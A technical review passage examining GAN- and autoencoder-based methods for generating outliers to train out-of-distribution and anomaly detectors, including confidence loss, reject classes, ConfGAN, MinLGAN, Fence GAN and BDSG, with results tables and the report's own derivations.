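2. Draw new noise, and update G to lower both the GAN loss and β times the uniformity term.
3. Draw labelled examples and more noise, and update the classifier to predict the labels correctly and to give uniform predictions on the generated samples.

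Lee and colleagues write that the procedure is guaranteed to converge because it steadily lowers the objective. But the first step raises the objective, so this argument fails.

For a fixed generator and β = 1, the ideal classifier has a simple form (own calculation):

$$P^*(y|x) = D^*(x)\,p_{\text{data}}(y|x) + \frac{1 - D^*(x)}{K}$$

Here D* is the best discriminator, $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}}+p_g)$. The prediction is a mixture of the true class probabilities and a uniform guess. For an unmistakable digit at a point where real and generated samples are equally dense, the confidence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Far from the data, the classifier has the same weakness as the discriminator, because the loss does not lower its confidence where the generator places no samples.

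### One hundred outliers in a wide or a narrow box

Lee and colleagues motivated the search for nearby outliers with a two-dimensional experiment. The classes were two Gaussian clusters inside a square from −50 to 50 on both axes. They trained a small network with the confidence loss, using 100 random points from the whole square as outliers. The network remained overconfident near the clusters. When they instead drew the 100 outliers from a smaller square, from −20 to 20, the network was confident only on the clusters and had low confidence across the rest of the large square, including the part with no training outliers.

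The wide square has one outlier per 100 square units, compared with one per 16 in the narrow square. Lee and colleagues expected that adding enough points to the wide square would give the same result, but the number needed grows quickly with dimension. If each side of the wide box is 2.5 times as long, matching the narrow box's density takes 6.25 times as many points in two dimensions and about $10^{312}$ times as many in 784 (own calculation).

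Lee and colleagues inferred that the effect of outliers at the boundary might extend to all OOD inputs. The experiment supports this for one pair of clusters and one bounded square.

### Results with CIFAR-10 and SVHN

For the main tests, Lee and colleagues trained a 13-layer VGG network, a standard image classifier of the time, on CIFAR-10 or SVHN. The OOD images came from the other of these two datasets, TinyImageNet (objects in 200 classes) and LSUN (scenes of ten kinds). A detector rejected images whose largest class probability fell below a threshold. The table gives the share of OOD images it rejected when it accepted 95% of normal ones. The "real outliers" column comes from classifiers trained with SVHN images as outliers when CIFAR-10 was normal, and vice versa.

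| Normal data | OOD images | No outliers | Real outliers | Joint GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7% | 99.8% (seen in training) | 25.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0% | 10.5% | 39.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 99.9% (seen in training) | 90.1% |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3% | 100.0% | 98.9% |

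The GAN improved detection in every row and barely changed classification accuracy, which went from 80.14% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.82% to 93.81% on SVHN. SVHN's house numbers were poor training outliers for the CIFAR-10 classifier, which learned to reject almost all of them but became slightly worse at rejecting TinyImageNet and LSUN. For the SVHN classifier, real CIFAR-10 images worked very well as training outliers, slightly better than the GAN. This may be because CIFAR-10 images are far more varied than house numbers.

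The CIFAR-10 gains start from a weak baseline. When trained without outliers, the VGG network had an AUROC of 0.407 on LSUN and 0.466 on SVHN, both worse than guessing. Training with the GAN raised these to 0.751 and 0.668. Later in 2018, Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a different architecture and no outliers, and it reached 0.850 on SVHN. The joint loss improved a poor detector, but these results do not show how much it would improve a better one.

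The joint method trains only on in-distribution data, which Lee and colleagues call remarkable, but they set aside 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to choose β, the batch size and the learning rate. They searched 126 combinations of 21 values of β, two batch sizes and three learning rates, and picked the one with the lowest detection error. A developer who knows nothing about future inputs could not do this, so the table probably overstates how well the method would work for them.

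Lee and colleagues also tried using samples from an ordinary GAN, trained beforehand to imitate the normal data, as the outliers. These samples often improved detection, but the joint method did better in all cases. In theory, a GAN that matches the data perfectly should not help at all, because the ideal confidence on clear images would drop to 0.55 everywhere. They suggested that the samples helped because real GANs match the data imperfectly and happen to produce a few boundary samples.

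An optional "pull-away" term spreads the generated images out by penalizing similarity between them. Adding it raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's rejection of LSUN from 39.1% to 49.1% but lowered its rejection of SVHN from 25.4% to 13.2%.

Training for uniform predictions may also make a classifier less accurate on altered images, which tests on clean images would not detect. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with the same kind of loss and real outliers. On inputs with label-preserving changes, such as added noise, its accuracy was more than 10% lower than with ordinary training. They did not test generated outliers.

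### Uncertainty as a stand-in for density

The generator never measures density. Lee and colleagues justify the uniformity term with the approximation

$$p_{\text{data}}(x) \approx \exp\bigl(\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot|x))\bigr)$$

which treats confident predictions as a sign of dense data. A one-dimensional example shows where this breaks down (own calculation). Let two equally common classes be Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at −10 and 10. The exact probability of the right-hand class is $1/(1+e^{-20x})$. It is 0.5 at x = 0 and already 0.993 at x = 0.25, so only a sliver between the classes is uncertain. The point x = 20 is ten standard deviations from the nearer class, just as x = 0 is, and its density is half as high. Yet the exact classifier is certain there, with an error of about $10^{-174}$.

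In this example the right-hand side of the approximation equals $\cosh(10x)$, which is 1 at x = 0, about $10^{43}$ at the centre of the right-hand class and about $4 \times 10^{86}$ at x = 20. Past the class centre, the density implied by the approximation keeps growing while the true density falls towards zero. A generator that follows the uniformity term from x = 13 would move back through the class towards the gap in the middle. Training lowers confidence on the outer side only if some generated samples land there.

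ReLU networks behave similarly for a more general reason. Hein and colleagues proved that scaling up almost any input by a large enough factor makes such a network assign one class a probability near 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have scores that change identically throughout one of the network's linear regions. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not directly apply to images.

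Uncertainty can also be high where data are plentiful. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives an example with two overlapping classes in which an ordinary classifier is least certain where training data are densest and grows more confident as the data thin out. Li and colleagues found a similar mismatch in ImageNet, where pictures that contain several of the labelled objects are in-distribution but classifiers are unsure which label to give them. Using uncertainty to separate these pictures from OOD images gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects many statements from the literature that softmax output does not measure a model's lack of knowledge.

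Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, defended softmax confidence against part of this criticism. If it contained no information about unfamiliarity, its AUROC would be 0.5, but published values for images range from 0.75 to 0.99. They attribute this to deep networks filtering their input for the features that distinguish their classes. An unrelated image usually has few of these features, or has them in odd combinations, so the network's internal activations are weak and fall near a boundary between classes. Such filtering isn't possible in low-dimensional examples. Their obvious outliers, like x = 20 above, are also magnified copies of the data, which have no close equivalent among images.

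Pearce and colleagues also measured the remaining error. For ResNet18 classifiers trained on five image datasets, softmax uncertainty had an average AUROC of 0.884, while a density model fitted to the activations just before the softmax layer reached 0.926. Uncertainty was therefore a usable but inferior substitute for density, at least for telling one dataset from another. However, these tests used existing images. A generator trained to find uncertain inputs may produce ones that do not have low density, and they did not test that.

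### A demonstration with a classifier that already knew the outliers

Lee and colleagues illustrated their generator on two Gaussian clusters. They first trained the classifier on outliers drawn from a box around the clusters, then used it to guide the generator. Samples from an ordinary GAN covered the clusters, while those from their GAN lay around the edges. In a similar demonstration on MNIST, they first trained the classifier to be uncertain on Gaussian noise. The resulting images looked less like digits than those of an ordinary GAN, although some still resembled digits.

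Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, objected that this classifier already contained the information that the generator was supposed to supply. Developers who had such nearby outliers would not need a GAN to produce them. Vernekar and colleagues repeated the experiment without giving the classifier this information, using data on opposite parts of a sphere's surface as two classes. After much tuning, the GAN did produce samples close to the data, but they lacked diversity and left parts of the boundary uncovered. The paper attributes this to the loss, which pushes samples towards uncertain regions but doesn't make them follow the whole boundary. It adds that coverage should be even harder in more than three dimensions.

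Lee and colleagues obtained their image results with the joint procedure, so the objection applies to the toy demonstration and not to those results. It still leaves unclear where the generated images lay relative to the data, since better detection alone does not show that they covered the boundary.

### Outliers from an autoencoder, and a reject class

*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same group, disputed the idea that uncertainty at the boundary spreads outwards. It proposed adding a reject class for the generated outliers instead of training for uniform predictions. In the ideal case, the probability of the reject class is $p_g/(p_{\text{data}}+p_g)$, which is 1 − D*, so it carries the same information as the confidence loss (own calculation). The two methods may still extrapolate differently,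 because far from the data a network without a reject class can become certain only of a normal class. A reject class allows the network to become certain that the input is foreign, but doesn't guarantee that it will. *ContraMap* (2026), which applies a reject class to robot mapping, makes a similar density argument for using one but assumes that the training noise is broadly spread.

In the second paper, Vernekar and colleagues replaced the GAN with a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a few latent numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the image from those numbers and a class label. They assumed that real images lie near a thin surface in pixel space, and that the decoder traces this surface. They then generated two kinds of outlier.

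Off-surface outliers start from a training image x. The decoder's Jacobian at that image shows which small pixel changes stay on the surface. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and 8 latent numbers, this leaves 776 independent directions that point away from it. The method picks a random direction v of length 1 among these and computes

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta v$$

where β is now a distance, drawn at random between 0.1 and 1. The changes mostly affect the background. They are also very faint. A vector of length 1 changes 784 pixels by a root-mean-square average of 1/28, or 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. At β = 0.1 the average change is smaller than one of the 255 steps between black and white (own calculation). The classifier therefore learns to reject some images that a person would read as ordinary digits. The reported tests do not cover digits with slight sensor noise, which such a detector might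 wrongly reject.

The method generates on-surface outliers from the latent space. For each class, it fits a Gaussian to the latent numbers of the training images and finds the ellipsoid that encloses 95% of them. It then samples points evenly from the ellipsoid's surface and decodes them into images. These images differ from the training images in the object itself. Sampling the whole surface also addresses the coverage problem, provided a Gaussian describes the class well.

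The table shows the share of OOD images wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of normal ones, so lower is better. EMNIST contains handwritten letters, and NotMNIST contains letters in printed fonts.

| Normal data | OOD images | Plain classifier | Lee and colleagues' method | Autoencoder and reject class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 1.6% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | EMNIST letters | 28.0% | 31.0% | 1.6% |
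| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 84.5% | 87.4% | 4.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 83.1% | 78.9% | 0.8% |
| MNIST digits 0–4 | MNIST digits 5–9 | 18.2% | 21.9% | 23.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST classes 0–4 | Fashion-MNIST classes 5–9 | 73.5% | 55.8% | 19.7% |

In these runs, the GAN-guided classifier was often no better than a plain one. The new method accepted far fewer OOD images in most rows, with almost no loss of classification accuracy. The exception was the test with unseen digits, where a plain classifier did best. Digits 5 to 9 are probably hard to detect because they share strokes and a plain background with digits 0 to 4.

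Vernekar and colleagues take the results as evidence that their outliers cover the boundary better. But they changed the generator and added the reject class at the same time, so the comparison with Lee and colleagues' method doesn't show how much each change contributed. They also tuned their settings on one OOD dataset for each kind of normal data, whereas some rival methods were tuned separately for every test. All the normal data were small greyscale images, including in *Training Reject-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection via Explicit Boundary Sample Generation*, the master's thesis in which Vernekar (2020) extended the work.

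A reject class alone does not ensure that a network rejects new kinds of outliers. Lee and colleagues tried one for CIFAR-10 with real SVHN images as the outliers, and the detector rejected 0.0% of LSUN images, compared with 10.5% for the confidence loss. They attributed this to overfitting to the training outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the reject class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

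### Outliers on which the classifier is confident

Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, reversed the generator's goal. Their ConfGAN generates inputs that are unlike the data but that the classifier labels confidently, and the classifier then learns to be uncertain about them. In the two-Gaussian example, such a generator could produce x = 20, where the classifier is wrongly confident and which a search for uncertain inputs would miss.

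The change to the loss is small. The classifier still lowers the uniformity term, but the generator now raises both that term and the GAN loss. Sricharan and Srivastava also swap the order of the two distributions in the generator's divergence. The swapped version cannot exceed log K, or 2.30 for ten classes, whereas the original has no upper limit, so a generator could keep raising it by making the classifier's predictions ever more extreme (own calculation). They keep the original order for the classifier because it gives stronger gradients towards uniform predictions.

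ConfGAN performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on the OOD inputs when the normal data were handwritten letters and digits and the OOD inputs were fashion pictures. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, its AUROC was on average about 12% higher than that of Lee and colleagues' method across SVHN, ImageNet and LSUN. Sricharan and Srivastava give most of their results as charts, without exact values or any measure of variation between runs.

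ConfGAN removes the competition between generator and discriminator that kept samples near the data, because both now do better when generated samples are easy to recognise. When trained on handwritten characters, the generator produced sharp fragments of them. As with the original method, no term makes the samples cover every region where the classifier is wrongly confident.

Hein and colleagues ran a similar search without a generator. They first trained classifiers to give uniform predictions on noise images, but found that the classifiers could still be highly confident on slightly altered versions of the noise. They then changed each pixel by up to 0.3 to find a nearby image on which the classifier was highly confident, and trained it to be uncertain on that image instead.

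## Changing the GAN's own loss: MinLGAN and Fence GAN

MinLGAN (2018) and Fence GAN (2019) are methods for finding the edge of the data without class labels or a separate classifier. Each changes the loss functions of an ordinary GAN so that the generator does not simply copy the data, then uses the discriminator as the detector. Both papers compare their methods with an earlier approach from semi-supervised learning, in which a deliberately poor generator helps train a better classifier.

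### Bad generators in semi-supervised learning

Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017) studied a GAN whose discriminator is also the classifier. The discriminator has one output for each of K real classes and an extra output for generated samples. It is trained to classify the labelled examples correctly, to place unlabelled examples in any of the K real classes, and to place generated samples in the extra class.

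If the generator matches the data perfectly, the best discriminator gives every point a probability of 1/2 of being real. This doesn't constrain how the discriminator divides the real points among the K classes. Dai and colleagues proved that in this case any classifier that is optimal on the labelled examples can be extended to an optimum of the whole objective, even if the classifier does badly on new images.

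They preferred a "complement generator", which fills the space between the classes. They based their argument on the network's last layer, where each class score is a linear function of the features below it and the score for "generated" is fixed at 0. Suppose the network mistakes an unlabelled 4 for a 9. Its score for 9 is then positive at both that image and a labelled 9. A linear score that is positive at two points is positive everywhere on the line between them. But that line crosses the gap between the classes, where generated samples force every class score below 0. The mistake is therefore impossible if generated samples fill the gap and the network handles all its training points correctly.

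To move samples into the gap, the generator minimises an extra term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated }x}\bigl[\log p(x)\;\mathbb{1}[p(x)>\epsilon]\bigr]$$

Here p(x) is the density of the real data, estimated by PixelCNN++, a separate network trained beforehand. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the density exceeds ε and 0 otherwise, so the term affects only samples in dense regions. Dai and colleagues set ε at the 10th percentile of the real images' densities. A feature-matching term keeps the samples near the data by matching the average activations of real and generated images in one of the discriminator's layers. Another term encourages variety among the samples.

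The low-density term made little difference in the experiments. With 100 labelled MNIST digits, it reduced the number of test errors from 85.0 to 79.5, but the standard deviations were 11.7 and 9.8. On SVHN, the error rate fell from 4.25% to 4.19%. Without the term, even the generator's most probable SVHN image had a log-density of −5,809, below the threshold of −5,622, so the term had no images to penalize. Dai and colleagues expected the same on CIFAR-10 and did not train a density model for it. Encouraging variety had a larger effect, lowering the error rate from 6.83% to 4.63% on SVHN and from 16.14% to 14.41% on CIFAR-10.

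Liu and Xiang (2020), in *How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?*, disputed the theory. They showed that an ideal discriminator fits the labelled examples as well as a purely supervised classifier would, whatever the generator produces, so the proof about perfect generators doesn't show that a bad one is necessary. They also considered the complement generator too strong an assumption, because it would have to produce every possible kind of fake input. They argued that some generated points between the classes are enough, and that ordinary training supplies them because the generator never becomes perfect. In their one-dimensional example, the generated distribution differed from the data but overlapped most of it.

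That may be enough for a classifier, which only has to separate known classes. An OOD detector also needs a boundary on the outer side of each class, so the coverage that Liu and Xiang consider unnecessary matters more for it. Later classification work has also used the bad generator. For example, *ScarceGAN* (2025) adopts it, including a low-density term, to identify rare classes in data collected over time.

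### MinLGAN: subtracting a divergence

Wang and colleagues applied a similar idea to anomaly detection in MinLGAN, short for minimum likelihood GAN. Their generator minimises

$$\bigl\|\mathbb{E}_{\text{real }x}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{noise }z}[f(G(z))]\bigr\| \;-\; a\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\tilde p_g)$$

The first part is feature matching, where f(x) stands for the activations in a middle layer of the discriminator. The second part subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, multiplied by a weight a. This divergence is the average of $\log(p_{\text{data}}/\tilde p_g)$ over real data. It is large when the generator gives real data a low density, so subtracting it rewards the generator for not reproducing real data.

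The tilde marks a density with noise added. An image generator's outputs occupy zero volume in pixel space, so without noise a typical real image would have a generated density of 0 and the divergence would be infinite. Wang and colleagues therefore use the density of G(z) + n, where n is independent random noise. The noise spreads out each output, which makes the density positive everywhere.

This density is still too hard to compute, because it averages over all noise vectors z that could have led to x. A third network, the encoder q, provides an estimate. It takes a real image and proposes noise vectors that the generator might turn into that image. Variational inference then gives a lower bound:

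$$\log\tilde p_g(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\bigl[\log p(x|z)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z|x)\,\|\,p_z\bigr)$$

The two sides are equal if the encoder finds the correct distribution of z. With Gaussian noise, $\log p(x|z)$ is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance between x and G(z). Each round of training updates the discriminator as usual, then trains the encoder to find outputs close to real images, then trains the generator to move those outputs away from the images. However, the generator is only lowering a lower bound, so if the encoder is poor, the bound can fall while the density does not.

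The subtracted term also doesn't specify where the samples should go. Suppose the data follow a standard Gaussian and feature matching compares only the means. A generator whose blurred samples have mean 0 and standard deviation 2 places many of them in the tail, and the divergence is 0.32. If the generator always outputs 0 and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the divergence is 47 (own calculation). Both generators match the mean, so the collapsed one has the lower loss because its divergence is larger, even though it produces no tail samples. Dai and colleagues had already warned that feature matching allows a generator to collapse to the average.

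Wang and colleagues used a small value for the weight a and warn that too large a value damages training. On two toy datasets, shaped like circles and moons, the generator placed most of its samples on the data without the extra term, but many landed in a narrow band around the data when the term was added.

### Ensembling accounts for most of MinLGAN's gain

Wang and colleagues ran the one-class test on CIFAR-10, repeating it 80 times for each class. The plain GAN had an average AUROC of 0.647, and the subtracted term raised it to 0.657. AUROC rose for seven classes, most for ships (from 0.715 to 0.755), and fell for cars, cats and frogs.

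Averaging the outputs of several separately trained MinLGAN discriminators raised the AUROC to 0.679. Discriminators with much larger outputs than the others can dominate this average, so Wang and colleagues also tried rescaling each one's outputs to a common range first, which raised the AUROC to 0.687. The subtracted term accounts for 0.010 of the total gain of 0.040, and ensembling accounts for 0.030.

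Wang and colleagues did not test an ensemble of plain GANs, so it is unknown how much of the final score depends on the tail term. *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection* found that ensembles of other GAN-based detectors generally outperformed single ones on MNIST, which suggests that an ensemble of plain GANs would also have outperformed a single plain GAN.

The comparison methods did nearly as well. Isolation forest, which scores a point by how few random splits separate it from the rest, averaged 0.641 without a neural network. An autoencoder averaged 0.615 but beat the rescaled ensemble on birds, deer and ships. Its score for cars was 0.358, far below chance.

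Wang and colleagues chose when to stop training by measuring performance on a small held-out set. This set presumably contained anomalies, since AUROC can't be computed without them, and that would have given them the same advantage that Lee and colleagues had when tuning their method. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) still uses the one-class CIFAR-10 test, running it with ten random seeds per class and reporting standard deviations, which Wang and colleagues left out of their table.

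On non-image data, the term helped even less. The AUROC stayed at 0.993 for network attacks and rose from 0.979 to 0.986 for space-shuttle sensor data. In two tests with forest-cover data, it rose from 0.793 to 0.798 and from 0.931 to 0.945. In the second test, an autoencoder scored 0.998.

### Fence GAN's three loss terms

Fence GAN gives the generator a more definite target. Ngo and colleagues define the boundary as the set of points where the discriminator's score equals a chosen number α, and train the generator to produce points with that score. Its loss has two terms:

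$$\mathcal{L}_G = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \log\bigl|\alpha - D(G(z_i))\bigr|}_{\text{encirclement}} \;+\; \beta\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \|G(z_i)-\mu\|}}_{\text{dispersion}}$$

N is the number of samples in a batch and μ is their average. The encirclement loss falls as a sample's score approaches α, whether the sample starts inside the data with a high score or far outside with a low one. An ordinary GAN is trained to make its samples overlap the data, and this loss is meant to prevent that.

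The dispersion loss, weighted by β, falls as the samples move away from their common centre. Without it, all the samples could gather at one spot on the boundary and still have the right score.

The discriminator has a weighted loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\bigl[-\log D(x_i) - \gamma\log\bigl(1-D(G(z_i))\bigr)\bigr]$$

As generated samples approach the data, the discriminator can no longer classify every real and generated point correctly. Setting γ below 1 penalizes mistakes on real data more than mistakes on generated data, so the decision boundary is less likely to extend into the real data.

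Ngo and colleagues illustrated these effects by training five models on a single two-dimensional Gaussian cluster:

- Run A used well-chosen settings. The samples approached the cluster from outside and formed a tight ring, and the discriminator gave low scores to points beyond it.
- Run B was an ordinary GAN. Its samples mixed with the data, and its decision boundary did not surround the cluster.
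- In run C, the samples gathered in one small region, and the discriminator classified most of the plane as normal. Ngo and colleagues use this run to show why encirclement needs dispersion.
- In run D, the samples formed a loose ring, which left the decision boundary well away from the data.
- In run E, the samples overlapped the data as in an ordinary GAN, despite the modified losses.

The method can therefore work in two dimensions, but whether it does depends on its settings. All five runs used only one cluster, and Dionelis and colleagues, who built a rival system, reported that Fence GAN left incomplete boundaries between separate clusters.

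The dispersion loss uses only the average distance from the centre, so it does not ensure that samples cover the whole boundary evenly, although the review *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes it as doing so. For example, samples spread evenly around a ring of radius 3 have an average distance of 3. If half of them instead sit at one point on the ring and half at the opposite point, the centre and the average distance stay the same, and so does the loss (own calculation). Dispersion therefore prevents collapse to one point but not to two. The review also mentions a system that avoids relying on a single centre by using several generators, one for each cluster of normal data.

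The encirclement loss is also unusual in that it gets steeper as a sample's score D approaches the target α. Its derivative with respect to D is 1/(D − α), so with α = 0.1 the slope is 2.5 at a score of 0.5 and 100 at a score of 0.11 (own calculation). Samples close to the target can then dominate an update, while those further away have little influence. With a squared difference, the samples furthest from the target would have the most influence.

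### How much of the data lies at the boundary?

The settings α and γ determine how much of the data lies in the boundary region once training reaches its ideal equilibrium. The derivation below is this report's own and omits the dispersion loss.

The discriminator's loss gives generated samples a weight of γ, so the best discriminator that Goodfellow and colleagues found for an ordinary GAN becomes

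$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + \gamma\,p_g(x)}$$

The encirclement loss is lowest when every generated point has a score of α. Setting D* equal to α and solving for the generated density gives

$$p_g(x) = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha\gamma}\,p_{\text{data}}(x)$$

at every point where the generator places samples. Within that region, the generator copies the shape of the data density, multiplied by a constant. Its total probability must be 1, so the region must contain the following share of the real data:

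$$P_{\text{data}}(\text{region}) = \frac{\alpha\gamma}{1-\alpha}$$

The datasets in the paper had these settings:

| Setting | α | γ | Share of real data in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 and KDD99 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Balance of an ordinary GAN | 0.5 | 1 | 100% |

For MNIST, the region would hold about 560 of the roughly 50,000 training images. If the data were a standard Gaussian and the region lay as far out as possible, it would begin 2.54 standard deviations from the centre, which is a reasonable tail. With the CIFAR-10 settings, it would begin at 0.67 standard deviations, where the density is still 80% of its peak, so a generator that reached this balance would copy the outer half of the data.

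The last row gives the usual GAN result, in which the generator matches all the data. Settings close to it should produce overlap like that in run E. Reducing γ shrinks the region without changing the target score, which also helps explain why the weighted loss keeps generated samples out of the bulk of the data.

The balance determines how much of the data's probability the region contains, but not where the region is. With the MNIST settings and Gaussian data, a narrow strip from −0.014 to 0.014 also contains 1.1% of the probability. A generator could place all its samples there, and the encirclement loss would be as low as for samples in the tails. The discriminator would then give its lowest score to the most typical data. Dispersion is needed to favor the outer region, and starting from samples outside the data, as in run A, probably helps.

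As with an ordinary GAN, the balance does not determine the discriminator's score where there are neither data nor generated samples. In run A, the discriminator happened to give low scores there. The derivation also assumes that training reaches the balance.

### Results on MNIST and KDD99

In the leave-one-out test on MNIST, Ngo and colleagues averaged three runs for each digit. Fence GAN had the highest area under the precision-recall curve for nine of the ten digits. It also did well on the digits 1, 7 and 9, where the other methods did poorly. The test set contained about 7,000 anomalies and 12,600 normal images, so random guessing would score about 0.36 (own calculation).

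Ngo and colleagues tuned α and γ for each dataset but describe only a training set and a test set. If they used test results to choose the settings, the comparison is biased towards Fence GAN. They also didn't remove the loss terms one at a time on real data, so the MNIST result supports the whole system rather than any single term.

KDD99 contains records of network connections. Attacks outnumber ordinary connections in the version of the dataset that Ngo and colleagues used, so they treated attacks as the normal class and trained the detector to find ordinary traffic. In the version of their paper published later in 2019, they reported that Fence GAN had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.9553. ALAD, a GAN-based detector with an added encoder, scored 0.9501. The difference of about 0.005 is smaller than the standard deviation across Fence GAN's ten runs, which was 0.02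 in the preprint, so the two methods performed about equally well in this test.

Fence GAN used the same α and γ for KDD99 as for CIFAR-10. At the ideal balance, its samples would have covered half the attack data, so its strong score on KDD99 does not show that the method works because it samples the tail.

### On CIFAR-10, the samples did not settle at the boundary

For CIFAR-10, Ngo and colleagues again withheld one class at a time. Fence GAN's AUROC was at least 0.60 for every class, and in the preprint they reported that it had the best result for all but one. In the published paper, they added ALAD to the comparison and claimed more narrowly that Fence GAN performed similarly across classes, while ALAD and an older system, GANomaly, varied more. For birds, Fence GAN scored 0.60 and GANomaly just above 0.50. These figures aren't comparable with MinLGAN's, which come from a one-class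 test.

Ngo and colleagues examined the scores more closely with ships as the anomaly. The average discriminator scores on test images and generated samples were:

| Images | Role in the test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | normal | 0.505 |
| Ships | anomalous | 0.521 |
| Generated images | training negatives | 0.543 |
| Dogs | normal | 0.669 |
| Birds | normal | 0.671 |
| Cats | normal | 0.686 |
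| Cars | normal | 0.717 |
| Trucks | normal | 0.737 |
| Deer | normal | 0.750 |
| Horses | normal | 0.752 |
| Frogs | normal | 0.795 |

The generated samples' scores were spread across the whole range from 0 to 1, although their average of 0.543 was close to the target of 0.5. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that the samples did not converge to α, but say that this did not significantly harm detection. The images looked fairly realistic, and their appearance had no visible relation to their scores. The encirclement loss may have contributed to the spread in scores, since it pulls hardest on samples that already have nearly the right score.

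The airplanes are a greater problem for the detector. The training data contained thousands of airplanes and no ships, yet airplanes scored lower on average than ships. A threshold that flagged most ships would therefore also flag many airplanes. Ngo and colleagues suggest that the two classes are hard to tell apart because they are similar. Another possible reason is that a generator can easily imitate plain sky or water, so generated samples are relatively common near pictures that contain them and lower those pictures' scores. The ships' scores clustered around 0.3 and 1.0, and the detector treated the ships in the second cluster as entirely normal.

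## A second generator guided by density: BDSG and TailGAN

Fence GAN trains its generator to produce samples with a chosen discriminator score, but the discriminator changes with every update, so the samples that receive that score change too. In BDSG and TailGAN, presented at two conferences in late 2020, Dionelis and colleagues instead train in two steps. They first train a model to learn the density of the normal data. They then train a second generator, B, to produce samples where that density is low but training data are still nearby.

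### Four terms in one loss

Let $p_g$ be the density that the first model has learned, and let $x_1$ to $x_M$ be training points. In each update, B turns N noise vectors into samples $b_i = B(z_i)$ and changes its parameters to lower

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\Bigl[\underbrace{w_{pr}\,p_g(b_i)}_{\text{density}} + \underbrace{w_d\,\min_j\|b_i - x_j\|}_{\text{distance}} + \underbrace{w_e\,p_g(b_i)\log p_g(b_i)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{w_{sc}}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\|z_i - z_j\|}{\|b_i - b_j\|}}_{\text{scattering}}\Bigr]$$

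TailGAN uses all four terms. BDSG has no entropy term and gives the density a weight of 1.

The density term pushes samples out of the bulk of the data. This term alone would be lowest infinitely far from the data, so the distance term pulls each sample towards its nearest training point.

The scattering term divides the distance between two noise vectors by the distance between their outputs. If two noise vectors 1 unit apart map to samples 0.1 apart, the ratio is 10. If the samples are 5 apart, it is 0.2. A generator that maps many noise vectors to nearly the same output therefore has a very large loss. Unlike Fence GAN's dispersion term, the scattering term also rules out a collapse onto two opposite points, because any two noise vectors mapped to the same point would have an infinite ratio. When Dionelis and colleagues removed the scattering term from BDSG, the generator collapsed.

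BDSG scores a test input by its density under the first model alone, so it does not need B for detection. The samples from B show what "strong anomalies" near the boundary look like, but the detector is not trained on them.

TailGAN's score combines the distance term with an indication of whether the input lies inside or outside the support. Distance alone would not be enough. If B's samples sit at −2.715 and 2.715, the boundary of a standard Gaussian at ε = 0.01, then the centre of the data, 0, is as far from the nearest sample as 5.43, which is far outside the data.

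### Density from an invertible network

For its two-dimensional experiments, BDSG uses the invertible residual network of Behrmann and colleagues. Each layer adds a correction to its input:

$$y = x + g(x)$$

The layer is invertible if g has a slope below 1 everywhere. The inverse has no formula, but repeating the step $x \leftarrow y - g(x)$ finds it. With g(x) = x/2 and y = 3, the successive guesses are 3, 1.5, 2.25 and 1.875. They approach the correct answer, 2, and the error halves each time.

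The density also requires the factor by which the layer scales volume. If J is the Jacobian of g, the logarithm of this factor is

$$\log\det(I + J) = \mathrm{tr}(J) - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(J^2)}{2} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(J^3)}{3} - \dots$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For g(x) = x/2, the first four terms add up to 0.401, and the exact value is log 1.5, or 0.405. Behrmann and colleagues estimate the traces with random vectors and stop after a few terms, typically five to ten, which leaves a small bias. *Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling* (2019) removes this bias. BDSG uses that version for MNIST and both versions for CIFAR-10.

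### Density from a GAN

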